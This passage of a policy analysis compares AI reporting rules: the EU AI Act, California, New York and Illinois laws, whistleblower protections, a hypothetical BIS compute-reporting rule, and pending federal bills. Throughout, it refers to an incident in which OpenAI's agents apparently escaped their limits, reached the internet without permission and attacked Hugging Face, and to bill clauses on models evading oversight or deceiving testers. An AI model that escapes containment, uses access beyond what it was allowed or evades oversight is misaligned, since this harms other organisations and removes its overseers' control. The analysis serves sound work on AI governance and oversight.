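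If the documents are not enough, or if the office suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and can impose a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

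The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but did not propose changing the date its enforcement powers begin. Arnold and Llerena, writing in late July 2026, still expected enforcement to begin soon. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the office has used its new powers, because it can request information without announcing it.

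Europe also defines incidents more broadly. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The deadlines are set in a code of practice that companies can sign to show how they comply. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day rule expressly includes cyberattacks involving the company's model, and it applies even if no one was hurt and there is no proof that the model was deceptive. OpenAI signed the code in 2025, which may explain why it notified the EU authorities about Hugging Face when California did not require a report.

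### Models that never reach the European market

These duties are much less certain to apply to a model that its developer never offers in Europe. They fall on companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, and the Act's definition of such models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. That could exempt the prototype behind the Hugging Face breach.

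Kwon and Casper read the Act more broadly. Its rules for AI systems apply when a company puts a system into service for its "own use", which they take to suggest that the Act covers a model once a company builds it into such a system. They consider the research exemption narrow because it applies only to systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. It would not cover a model that writes code for a company's products. But the Act refers to own use "in the Union", so the argument is stronger for a developer whose engineers use the model in Dublin than for one that runs it only in San Francisco.

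The Act's preamble can be cited both for and against covering models used only internally. It excludes models used for purely internal processes if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always have to meet the relevant obligations. Courts use a preamble to interpret a law, but it can't create a duty that the articles do not contain.

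The Commission's guidelines may settle many cases in practice, because they treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If an internal model shares its pre-training with a product on sale in Europe, the AI Office has a good argument that it can ask about both. Its case is weakest for a model that has its own pre-training run and stays inside an American company.

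Even if Kwon and Casper are right, the office would learn less about internal models than about models on the market. Under the code, a developer must submit a detailed report on a model only when it puts the model on the market. Kwon and Casper note that the main document for internal systems is the company's general safety framework. Incident reporting applies throughout a model's life, so the office might hear about an internal model only after something has gone wrong.

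### Can federal officials see any of this?

A report to state or European officials helps the federal government only if those officials can pass it on. California and Illinois may send critical safety incident reports to the federal government after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. California may also forward reports from protected employees. Neither state's law lists summaries of risk from internal use among the documents officials may share.

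Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, because summaries about internal models may be the state reports most relevant to national security. Emergency-management agencies have few people who can judge whether a model is dangerously good at hacking, and the federal agencies that do have such people may never see the summary. The laws order officials to limit access to staff who need to know, so a cautious state lawyer would probably advise against sharing the summary, even though the laws arguably do not expressly forbid it.

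New York's law allows more sharing. Its office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, which appears to include federal agencies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange these reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The platform suits New York because the office is part of the Department of Financial Services. Federal officials would receive the reports only if New York agreed to give them access to the platform or sent the reports separately. New York has no reports to share yet because developers' duties under its law begin in January 2027.

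New York's law exempts the reports from the state's public-records law, but that exemption doesn't bind federal agencies. If New York sent a summary to a federal agency, whether it stayed secret would depend on the federal rules for confidential business information. A developer would therefore want New York to obtain a promise of confidentiality before sending it.

Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries only if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Arnold and Llerena recommend that the United States use this provision. But the Trump administration has often attacked European regulation of American technology companies, so asking the EU for the information would be awkward. For now, American officials would do better to ask developers such as OpenAI directly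 what they told the AI Office.

### Washington's attempt to override the states

President Trump prefers a single national policy to separate state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that tried to limit the laws through Justice Department lawsuits and the threat of less federal broadband funding, as IAPP reported.

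The order did not cancel any state law. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law, but a president's instructions to his own officials do not unless a statute supports them. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that a challenge would need a court case or further agency action, and advises companies to assume that the California and New York laws remain fully in force.

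The government could argue that state laws burden interstate commerce, because a company can't easily build one model for California and another for Texas. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California law that forced pig farmers in other states to change how they raised their animals. Publishing a framework and sending in a summary every three months is a lighter burden than making those changes.

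Congress could override the state laws at any time, but it had not enacted a comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the state laws' core elements as an inspiration for a possible federal bill. Meanwhile, the states have acted as if their laws will last. In November, New York was registering developers and California was planning stricter rules.

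California and New York let officials designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict as their own, and developers can then follow that standard instead. Unlike California, New York would still require a copy of every report. In Illinois, the federal standard would also have to require independent audits. All three states allow federal guidance to qualify as well as federal law. A state could therefore, in principle, designate suitable voluntary federal guidance, and a developer that chose to follow it would break state law if it failed to comply.

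SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If the Pentagon commissioned a model under a contract that forbade the developer to discuss it, the developer could withhold information about that model from California.

### What employees may reveal

Employees can tell officials about things that developers don't have to report. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to punish a protected employee for reporting concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. It also bans contracts that prevent such disclosures. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law.

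These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not qualify. The engineer can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, but training a dangerous model is usually legal.

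If a protected employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give an employee who files a complaint monthly updates on what they have done about it.

Illinois has adopted nearly the same rules, and its whistleblower provisions start in 2027, a year before the audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general employment law partly makes up for this by protecting any employee who tells a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. New York may therefore protect an engineer outside the safety team better than California does. In Europe,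 the AI Office runs a confidential channel for tips, and EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. An employee in San Francisco could use the channel but would struggle to enforce European protections against an American employer.

None of the American laws clearly protects someone who takes a concern to a private evaluator. This lack of clear protection became a pressing issue on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

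The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. Even if Korbak's account is correct, SB 53 might not protect him. Safety researchers may well count as protected employees, but METR is a private nonprofit, not a public authority or a manager at OpenAI. A researcher who took the same information to the California attorney general would have a better claim to protection if it pointed to a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law.

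## What would the revoked reporting have revealed?

This section assumes that BIS adopted its September 2024 proposal unchanged before President Biden left office, and that President Trump kept it. Neither happened, but the text of the proposed rule is public, and enough is known about 2025 and 2026 to work out roughly what companies would have had to report. The first notices would have been due on 15 January 2025, and companies would have sent eight rounds by the end of 2026. For simplicity, the section also assumes that every company complied, answered truthfully and did not shrink its training runs to avoid reporting them.

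### How big is a run of 10^26 operations?

A typical 2024 AI chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second. In a real training run it performs well under half that many, because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 chips perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second. They would pass the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

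The same 100,000 chips would be right at the rule's other threshold, which covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. Utilization doesn't affect a theoretical maximum, so the total is 100,000 × 10^15 = 10^20. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of the time, is slightly slower than 10^15 operations per second, so a company would have needed about 101,000 of them.

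That calculation assumes that the chips use 16-bit numbers. They can also use 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let an H100 work twice as fast, so about 50,500 H100s would reach the reporting threshold. The Federal Register notice did not specify which to assume. A company with 75,000 H100s could have counted at 16 bits and concluded that its cluster was too small to report, while BIS could have counted at 8 bits and disagreed. BIS would have had the better argument if the company trained its models at 8 bits, since the rule referred to a cluster's maximum "for AI training".

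By 2026 the leading developers had far more chips than this. Epoch AI estimates that one data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, it could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about four days.

### Which models passed the threshold?

Companies rarely publish how much computation they use to train their models, so outsiders have to estimate it. Where they can, researchers at Epoch AI multiply the number of chips by the length of the training run, or work from the size of the model and its training data. Otherwise they infer the computation from how well the model does on standard tests. When they tried this method on models whose training computation they knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

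| Model | Epoch AI's estimate of operations in training | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | About 5 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26, probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 | Uncertain |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25, but its likely cost suggests at least 2 × 10^26 | Uncertain |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Less than GPT-4.5 | Uncertain |
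| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.4 × 10^25, between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 | Almost certainly not |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | No figure | Unknown |

Epoch AI grades the estimates in its main database as accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. Grok-3 would have passed the threshold even if its estimate were three times too high. Claude Opus 4 is in the speculative group, where a factor of 30 either way gives a range of 5 × 10^24 to 4.5 × 10^27. The range in the table is Epoch AI's more specific guess for that model.

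Estimates conflict on whether GPT-4.5 exceeded the threshold. The estimate in the table puts it below, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a rough figure of $200 million for its pre-training. Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, or about $100 million for every 10^26 operations. At that price, $200 million would have paid for about twice the threshold. Under the rule, BIS would have known whether the model exceeded the threshold, because OpenAI would have had to decide whether to report it.

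Much less is public about the models that followed. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations in training. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, counting only notable models that are publicly known. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, yet in September 2026 it still listed Grok 4, released more than a year earlier, as the largest known training run. Companies have probably trained larger models without publishing the figures.

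The number of chips Anthropic uses also suggests that Mythos probably passed the threshold, although this is an inference and not a measurement of Mythos. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s, with a 90 percent range from 842,000 to 1.72 million. Training a model on a sixth of them for three months at 40 percent utilization would have used about 6 × 10^26 operations.

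### The notice due on 15 October 2026

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported that the run had moved from November to January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

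Each notice under the rule would have covered plans for the following six months.

| Notice due | Covers plans until | Would it have included Anthropic's run? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2026 | 15 October 2026 | No, because the run was to start in November |
| 15 July 2026 | 15 January 2027 | Yes, if Anthropic already planned to start in November |
| 15 October 2026 | 15 April 2027 | Yes, whether Anthropic then planned to start in November or January |

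The October notice should therefore have included the run, provided that Anthropic was planning it by then and expected it to exceed 10^26 operations. Both are very likely. A company planning to start a large run in November has normally reserved the chips by mid-October. From July to September 2026, Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At Grok 4's training cost per operation, a run of 10^26 operations would have cost about one percent of that.

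If BIS had sent its questions on the day the notice arrived, Anthropic's answers would have been due on 14 November, 16 days before Amodei's announcement. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's essay, in which he wrote that the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The rule's required topics included the protection of model weights, so officials could have learned that Anthropic was about to train a more powerful model with security that it soon judged inadequate.

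BIS might have learned about the delay itself later than everyone else, because the rule did not require companies to correct a notice when their plans changed. If Anthropic decided on the delay after answering BIS's questions, it could have waited until the next notice, on 15 January 2027, to report it.

### What officials would have learned

In the table, "revealed" means that the rule's text called for the information from any company that passed a threshold. "Partly revealed" means that the text called for only some of the information, or that BIS would have received it late. "Not revealed" means that the text did not call for the information, although BIS could have asked for it.

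| What the developer knows | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs | Revealed | Companies had to report runs above 10^26 operations up to six months ahead |
| Computing clusters | Revealed | Companies had to report large clusters, including planned ones |
| Security of model weights | Revealed | A required topic for BIS's questions |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Partly revealed | BIS would have received the results of tests that companies ran, but the rule did not require any tests |
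| Unreleased models | Partly revealed | The rule applied before release, but only runs and clusters above the thresholds triggered it |
| Incidents | Partly revealed | The fourth topic covered them, but with no deadline tied to the event |
| Training methods | Not revealed | BIS asked about training activities and had no specific question about efficiency |
| AI's share of research work | Not revealed | Absent from the required topics |

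The rule would have helped most by telling officials about planned training runs. Epoch AI notes that companies use most of the computing power for a model several months before releasing it, so officials who heard about a run before it started could have had most of a year to prepare for the model. Nothing now in force in the United States gives them this advance notice.

The cluster reports would have been useful too, but they would often have come from cloud providers rather than AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from providers such as Microsoft and Amazon. The rule applied to anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, and a developer could have argued that renting is none of these. BIS would then have had good information about the country's largest clusters, but would have had to ask whose models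 were on them.

Officials would have received the company's own description of how it secures its model weights. That is much more than most companies publish, but it can't replace testing the defenses by trying to break in. A company could also have argued that it owed no test results for a model still in training, because BIS required results for "any developed" model, which suggests a finished one.

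Whether the rule would have covered an unreleased model depends largely on what counts as a new training run. The rule defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", and gave reinforcement learning as an example, so a company that used more than 10^26 operations to refine an existing model would have had to report it. But many internal models are lower-compute variants of one large base model. BIS would have learned about the base model but not necessarily about each variant, and the prototype behind the Hugging Face breach could have been a base model or a variant.

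The breach also shows how late reports of incidents would have been under the rule. A notice would have been due on 15 July 2026, two days after the attack ended and before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Even if BIS had immediately asked about escaped agents, OpenAI would have had until 14 August to answer. By then it had announced its role, and its staff had told a conference about the earlier escapes in May.

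The rule would have revealed least about how companies make their models. BIS wrote that it needed to know how they trained models "to respond to different kinds of inputs", but it wanted this to judge whether the models were reliable. It did not ask how much computation a new method saved or request figures like OpenAI's pre-training loss. An official could have guessed that a company's methods had improved if its test results got better while its training runs stayed the same size. The rule's list of dangerous capabilities also omitted automating AI research, which few officials were thinking about in 2024.

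### What the rule would have missed

The threshold was too high to cover many of the best models of its time. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much computation as GPT-4. Three times GPT-4's estimated computation is about 6 × 10^25 operations, well under the threshold. Until late 2025, a developer could therefore compete at the frontier without training a model large enough to report.

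GPT-5 is the best example. If OpenAI had followed the pattern of its earlier releases, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI instead used a smaller model and put more effort into post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that new methods for teaching models to reason let developers cut pre-training tenfold and get the same performance. Suppose a company needed 2 × 10^26 operations of pre-training and 2 × 10^24 of post-training under the old approach. Under the new one, it could build an equally capable model with 2 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and the same post-training. The first model would have used about twice the threshold, and the second about a fifth of it.

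Developers can also make a model more capable after training by giving it better tools, letting it reason for longer, or having many copies work together. None of this counts as training under the rule's definition, because the model isn't learning from data. A company could have made a model much better at hacking this way without starting anything it had to report.

The rule also did not specify whether to add together the computation from pre-training and reinforcement learning, though its definition covered both. If a company spent 7 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and later 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total would exceed the threshold but neither stage would. The company's lawyers would presumably have advised against adding them. Epoch AI raises a harder question that the rule did not address, which is whether a small model's total should include the computation used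 to train a large model that wrote its training data.

Splitting a training run between sites would have been less of a problem. Epoch AI suggests that developers may increasingly spread training across several clusters. The rule treated machines as one cluster only if the links between them were fast enough, so each site might have fallen below the cluster threshold. But the threshold for training runs counted operations wherever they took place, so the run itself would still have been reportable.

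BIS would have depended on companies to count their operations correctly, but it could have roughly checked their reports by comparing each company's runs with its clusters. A cluster at the threshold, running at 40 percent utilization, performs about 3 × 10^26 operations in a quarter, enough for three reportable runs. If its owner reported none, BIS could have asked how the cluster was being used, but the company might have had an innocent answer. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve customers, and in 2024 most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. New methods also come from those experiments, each of which is far too small to report.

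Reporting every three months was probably reasonable in 2024, when a run of 10^26 operations required long planning, but it would have worked less well by 2026. A company that decided on 16 October to start such a run on 1 November, using 100,000 chips, would have passed the threshold by the end of November. BIS would not have heard about the run until 15 January. Amodei described American frontier companies as "rarely more than a few months apart", so the three months between reports could have been as long as the leader's entire lead.

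### Could BIS have kept up?

Supporters of the rule could reply that BIS never meant it to stay fixed. BIS promised in the notice to update the thresholds as technology changed, and the notice let it send follow-up questions.

Updating the thresholds as promised would probably have been slow. BIS wrote the numbers into the rule itself, so changing them would normally have required another proposal and another round of public comment. BIS took more than ten months to produce the first proposal. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs grow almost fourfold in that time.

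BIS also seems to have been considering raising the threshold, since it wrote that updates might limit the number of additional companies that had to report. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to raise a fixed threshold or cope with more than 200 models above 10^26 by 2030. But better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold, so BIS could not have satisfied both concerns with a single number.

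It could have lowered the threshold to 10^25, the level in the EU's AI Act, without much trouble in 2025. Around the middle of that year, Epoch AI listed 33 models known or believed to be above that level, and the American ones came from only seven companies: Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All seven were large or well-funded, and some would already have been reporting.

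The follow-up questions are the stronger part of the reply. The rule said that BIS's questions "must address, but may not be limited to" its four topics, and the fourth was already very broad. The questions could also cover a company's dual-use foundation models in general, and the rule's definition of such a model did not mention 10^26 operations. So once a company had reported one large run or cluster, BIS could have asked about its smaller models too. It could have asked every developer the same questions each quarter about escaped agents, efficiency gains and the share of research done by AI. Companies might have objected that some of these had too little to do with the national defense, but most would probably have answered. The items marked "not revealed" in the table could then have scored higher.

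That would have required officials who knew what to ask and had time to read the answers. It would also have required a company to report a run or cluster above the thresholds, because BIS was to send its questions only after such a report. If OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 to be just under 10^26 and left Microsoft to report the clusters OpenAI rented, OpenAI might have had nothing to report in early 2025. In that case, the quarterly rule would not have led to any questions about GPT-5 before its release that August, though BIS could still have sent OpenAI a separate survey, as it had in January 2024.

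## Should the United States require reporting again?

Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would again require developers to report to the federal government. A law written for AI would end the argument over whether the Defense Production Act allows the government to require reporting. None of the bills had passed by the start of December 2026, and any bill not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

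### The main proposals

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the House on 25 June. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which developers and models to cover, based largely on what the models can do. A covered developer would have seven days to report that a model had tried to evade human oversight or enter a system without permission, or that someone had stolen the model's weights. It would also have to report dangerous abilities in hacking or weapons development, and near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm.

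Moran's bill covers a model's ability to speed up AI research only if the model shows it "when unprompted". Engineers normally give a model instructions when they use it for research, so a company could argue that this clause rarely applies. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, released a policy proposal rather than a bill. It would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026).

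The broadest plan began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published on 4 June. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the draft would require large developers to report critical safety incidents to CAISI, give CAISI $100 million a year for three years, and override state laws on AI development for the same period. On 23 July the sponsors introduced a revised version of its frontier-model section as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would send the reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Under state laws, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified.

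Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* nine months earlier. This is the bill Kwon and Casper criticised because regulators would have to know which company to investigate. The Energy Department would test advanced models and could ask developers for anything it needed for the tests. A developer that refused could not release its model. The bill sets no deadline for reporting incidents.

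| | AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran) | FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Developers that Commerce designates | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; many duties apply only to those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations |
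| What they disclose | Incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities | Incidents and, for large developers, summaries of the risk from internal use | Code, training data, weights and details of training |
| Who receives it | Commerce Department | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Energy Department |
| Deadline | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or under way | 72 hours for incidents, or 24 hours to law enforcement if death or serious injury is imminent; every three months for internal use | On request |
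| Penalty | Up to $2 million a day | Up to $1 million a day | At least $1 million a day |
| Status | Sent to a House committee in June 2026 | Sent to House committees in July 2026 | Sent to a Senate committee in September 2025 |

After the Hugging Face breach, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bill was still listed as pending in committee that month (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A week later, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) described a Senate measure that would have the FTC enforce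 disclosure.

Dario Amodei wants a law that goes well beyond disclosure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed that companies assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and host evaluators in their offices. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei calls this an early outline. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the proposal was poorly received outside Anthropic. Safety advocates had already complained that Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in October, would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

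### The case for a duty

Moran presents his bill as an early-warning system, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). Such a system might have helped this summer, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had noticed in late May that agents had reached the internet without permission. If the bill had been in force and had covered the model, OpenAI would have had to tell Commerce by early June, about a month before the attack. Officials might not have prevented the attack, but they could have asked how OpenAI was containing its agents and why it was still running the tests.

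A duty to report would also help the companies that are already candid. Disclosure can attract scrutiny, as OpenAI found when Hawley opened his inquiry. If every developer has to report, reporting no longer draws attention to a particular company. This depends on officials catching at least some of the companies that stay silent. Otherwise, the law adds to the burden on honest companies only.

The third argument is that reports give Congress evidence for laws it might pass later. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may act too late. Reports collected in the meantime could show, for example, whether agents escape their limits twice a year or twice a week, a question Casar could not get OpenAI to answer.

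There is broad support for making some disclosure compulsory. When President Trump signed the voluntary order in June, Hawley, Carson and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, all called for mandatory review (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI published its own plan for a federal framework the same day (OpenAI, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). There is less agreement on what the rules should contain. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compared five developers' positions and found a variety of proposals without clear rules. The developers also have commercial reasons for their positions. Anthropic, for example, already hosts evaluators, so a law that required them would cost its rivals more.

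### The objections

**Theft.** John Villasenor warned in 2024 that a government list of computing clusters would attract hackers, and the same concern applies to any store of developers' secrets. In January 2024, hackers broke into a system run by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, that held security plans chemical plants were legally required to submit. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied the plans, but could not rule out that they had seen them.

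The best reply is that most useful reports contain little worth stealing. A thief might learn from an incident report how an agent had escaped, and could perhaps exploit the same flaw before the company fixed it, but could not use the report to run or copy the model. The objection is much stronger against the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would let officials collect weights and code. The Energy Department guards nuclear weapons designs, so it is better prepared than most agencies to protect them, but every extra copy gives thieves another target. Officials can avoid this by examining the weights on the developer's premises.

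An agency may not have enough staff who can understand what developers send it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, made a related criticism of OpenAI's plan. It said the plan's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. There is also no established profession of certified assessors yet. The institute expects both the methods and the profession to take years to build.

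That is a good reason not to make everything depend on audits at once, but a weaker reason to delay simple reports. An official doesn't need a new science of evaluation to understand that 700 agents have attacked another company, or that a developer plans to start a very large training run in March. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to report under its rule, so a small team could read everything they sent. The objection still applies to test results and risk assessments, which officials could easily misread or file away.

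Adam Thierer and Nancy Mace worried in 2024 that reporting would lead to control over which models companies could build. The 2026 proposals suggest they were right that policy would move in that direction. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require the Energy Department to recommend licensing requirements and develop options that include "potential nationalization". The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Four weeks after introducing his reporting bill, Moran joined Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in proposing to let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office.

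Supporters can answer that the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 with no reporting duty in place, so withholding information does not protect companies from control. Moran's bill also forbids officials to use a report to regulate the company that sent it, except to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. Most restrictions on a frontier model would fit that exception, so the prediction that reporting will make control easier still stands. Easier control is a reason to oppose reporting only if officials would use it badly, and they would probably use it worse without the information.

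**Cost and competition with China.** Trump postponed his June order because he did not want to "get in the way of" the US lead over China. Companies' complaints are more specific. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes criticism of the "aggressive auditing regime" in the draft Great American AI Act.

The burden on developers is not a good reason to oppose incident reports or notices of training runs, though it has some force as an objection to frequent audits. BIS estimated that its quarterly reporting rule would take 5,000 hours of work a year. At $200 an hour, that is $1 million for the whole industry, or about 0.3 percent of what a single company at the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold spends on AI each year. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to open their records, staff and systems to a licensed assessor that reported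 at least every six months. That could take up senior engineers' time, though the leading companies have already promised to hire auditors.

A reporting requirement could discourage testing. Ronald Dye's work on disclosure suggests that a developer that expects bad results may prefer not to run the test. Moran's bill could create this incentive because the duty to report begins when a company knows or reasonably believes there is something to report. The bill exempts some misbehavior that testers deliberately provoke, such as a model's attempt to deceive them, so a company can run that kind of test without reporting every result. But the exemption does not cover dangerous capabilities, so a developer that tests for them may have to report what it finds.

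Limits on how officials may use the reports would reduce this incentive but not remove it. To answer this objection fully, a law would have to require developers to run the tests as well as report the results. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this by requiring large developers to publish a framework for assessing their models and hire someone to check that they followed it. This is the most serious of the five objections to a law that requires only the reporting of results.

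Together, the objections make a weak case against requiring developers to report large training runs and serious incidents in a few pages. They give Congress better reasons to hesitate before collecting model weights or relying on risk assessments that nobody yet knows how to check.

### What should trigger a report?

A compute threshold gives officials notice before a model exists, but better training methods gradually make it obsolete. The FRONTIER Act would fix one flaw in BIS's proposal by counting pre-training and later refinement together, but would introduce another by letting officials raise the threshold and not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computation, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let officials propose a broader or narrower definition, but Congress would have to approve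 it before it took effect.

Capability thresholds, which Moran favours, are based directly on what officials care about. A small model that is very good at hacking would count, while a large one that is not might be exempt. But nobody knows a model's capabilities until someone has tested it, so these thresholds can't give notice of a training run. They could also miss secret models, because if Commerce named covered models one by one, it could not name a prototype it didn't know about.

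The third option is to cover developers instead of models. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued for this in its May *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), because a system's abilities depend on the underlying model, the software around it and the computing power it uses. A company that spent $1 billion on AI would have to report on all its important models, whatever their size. This avoids most arguments about how to count operations, and spending is hard to hide from an auditor.

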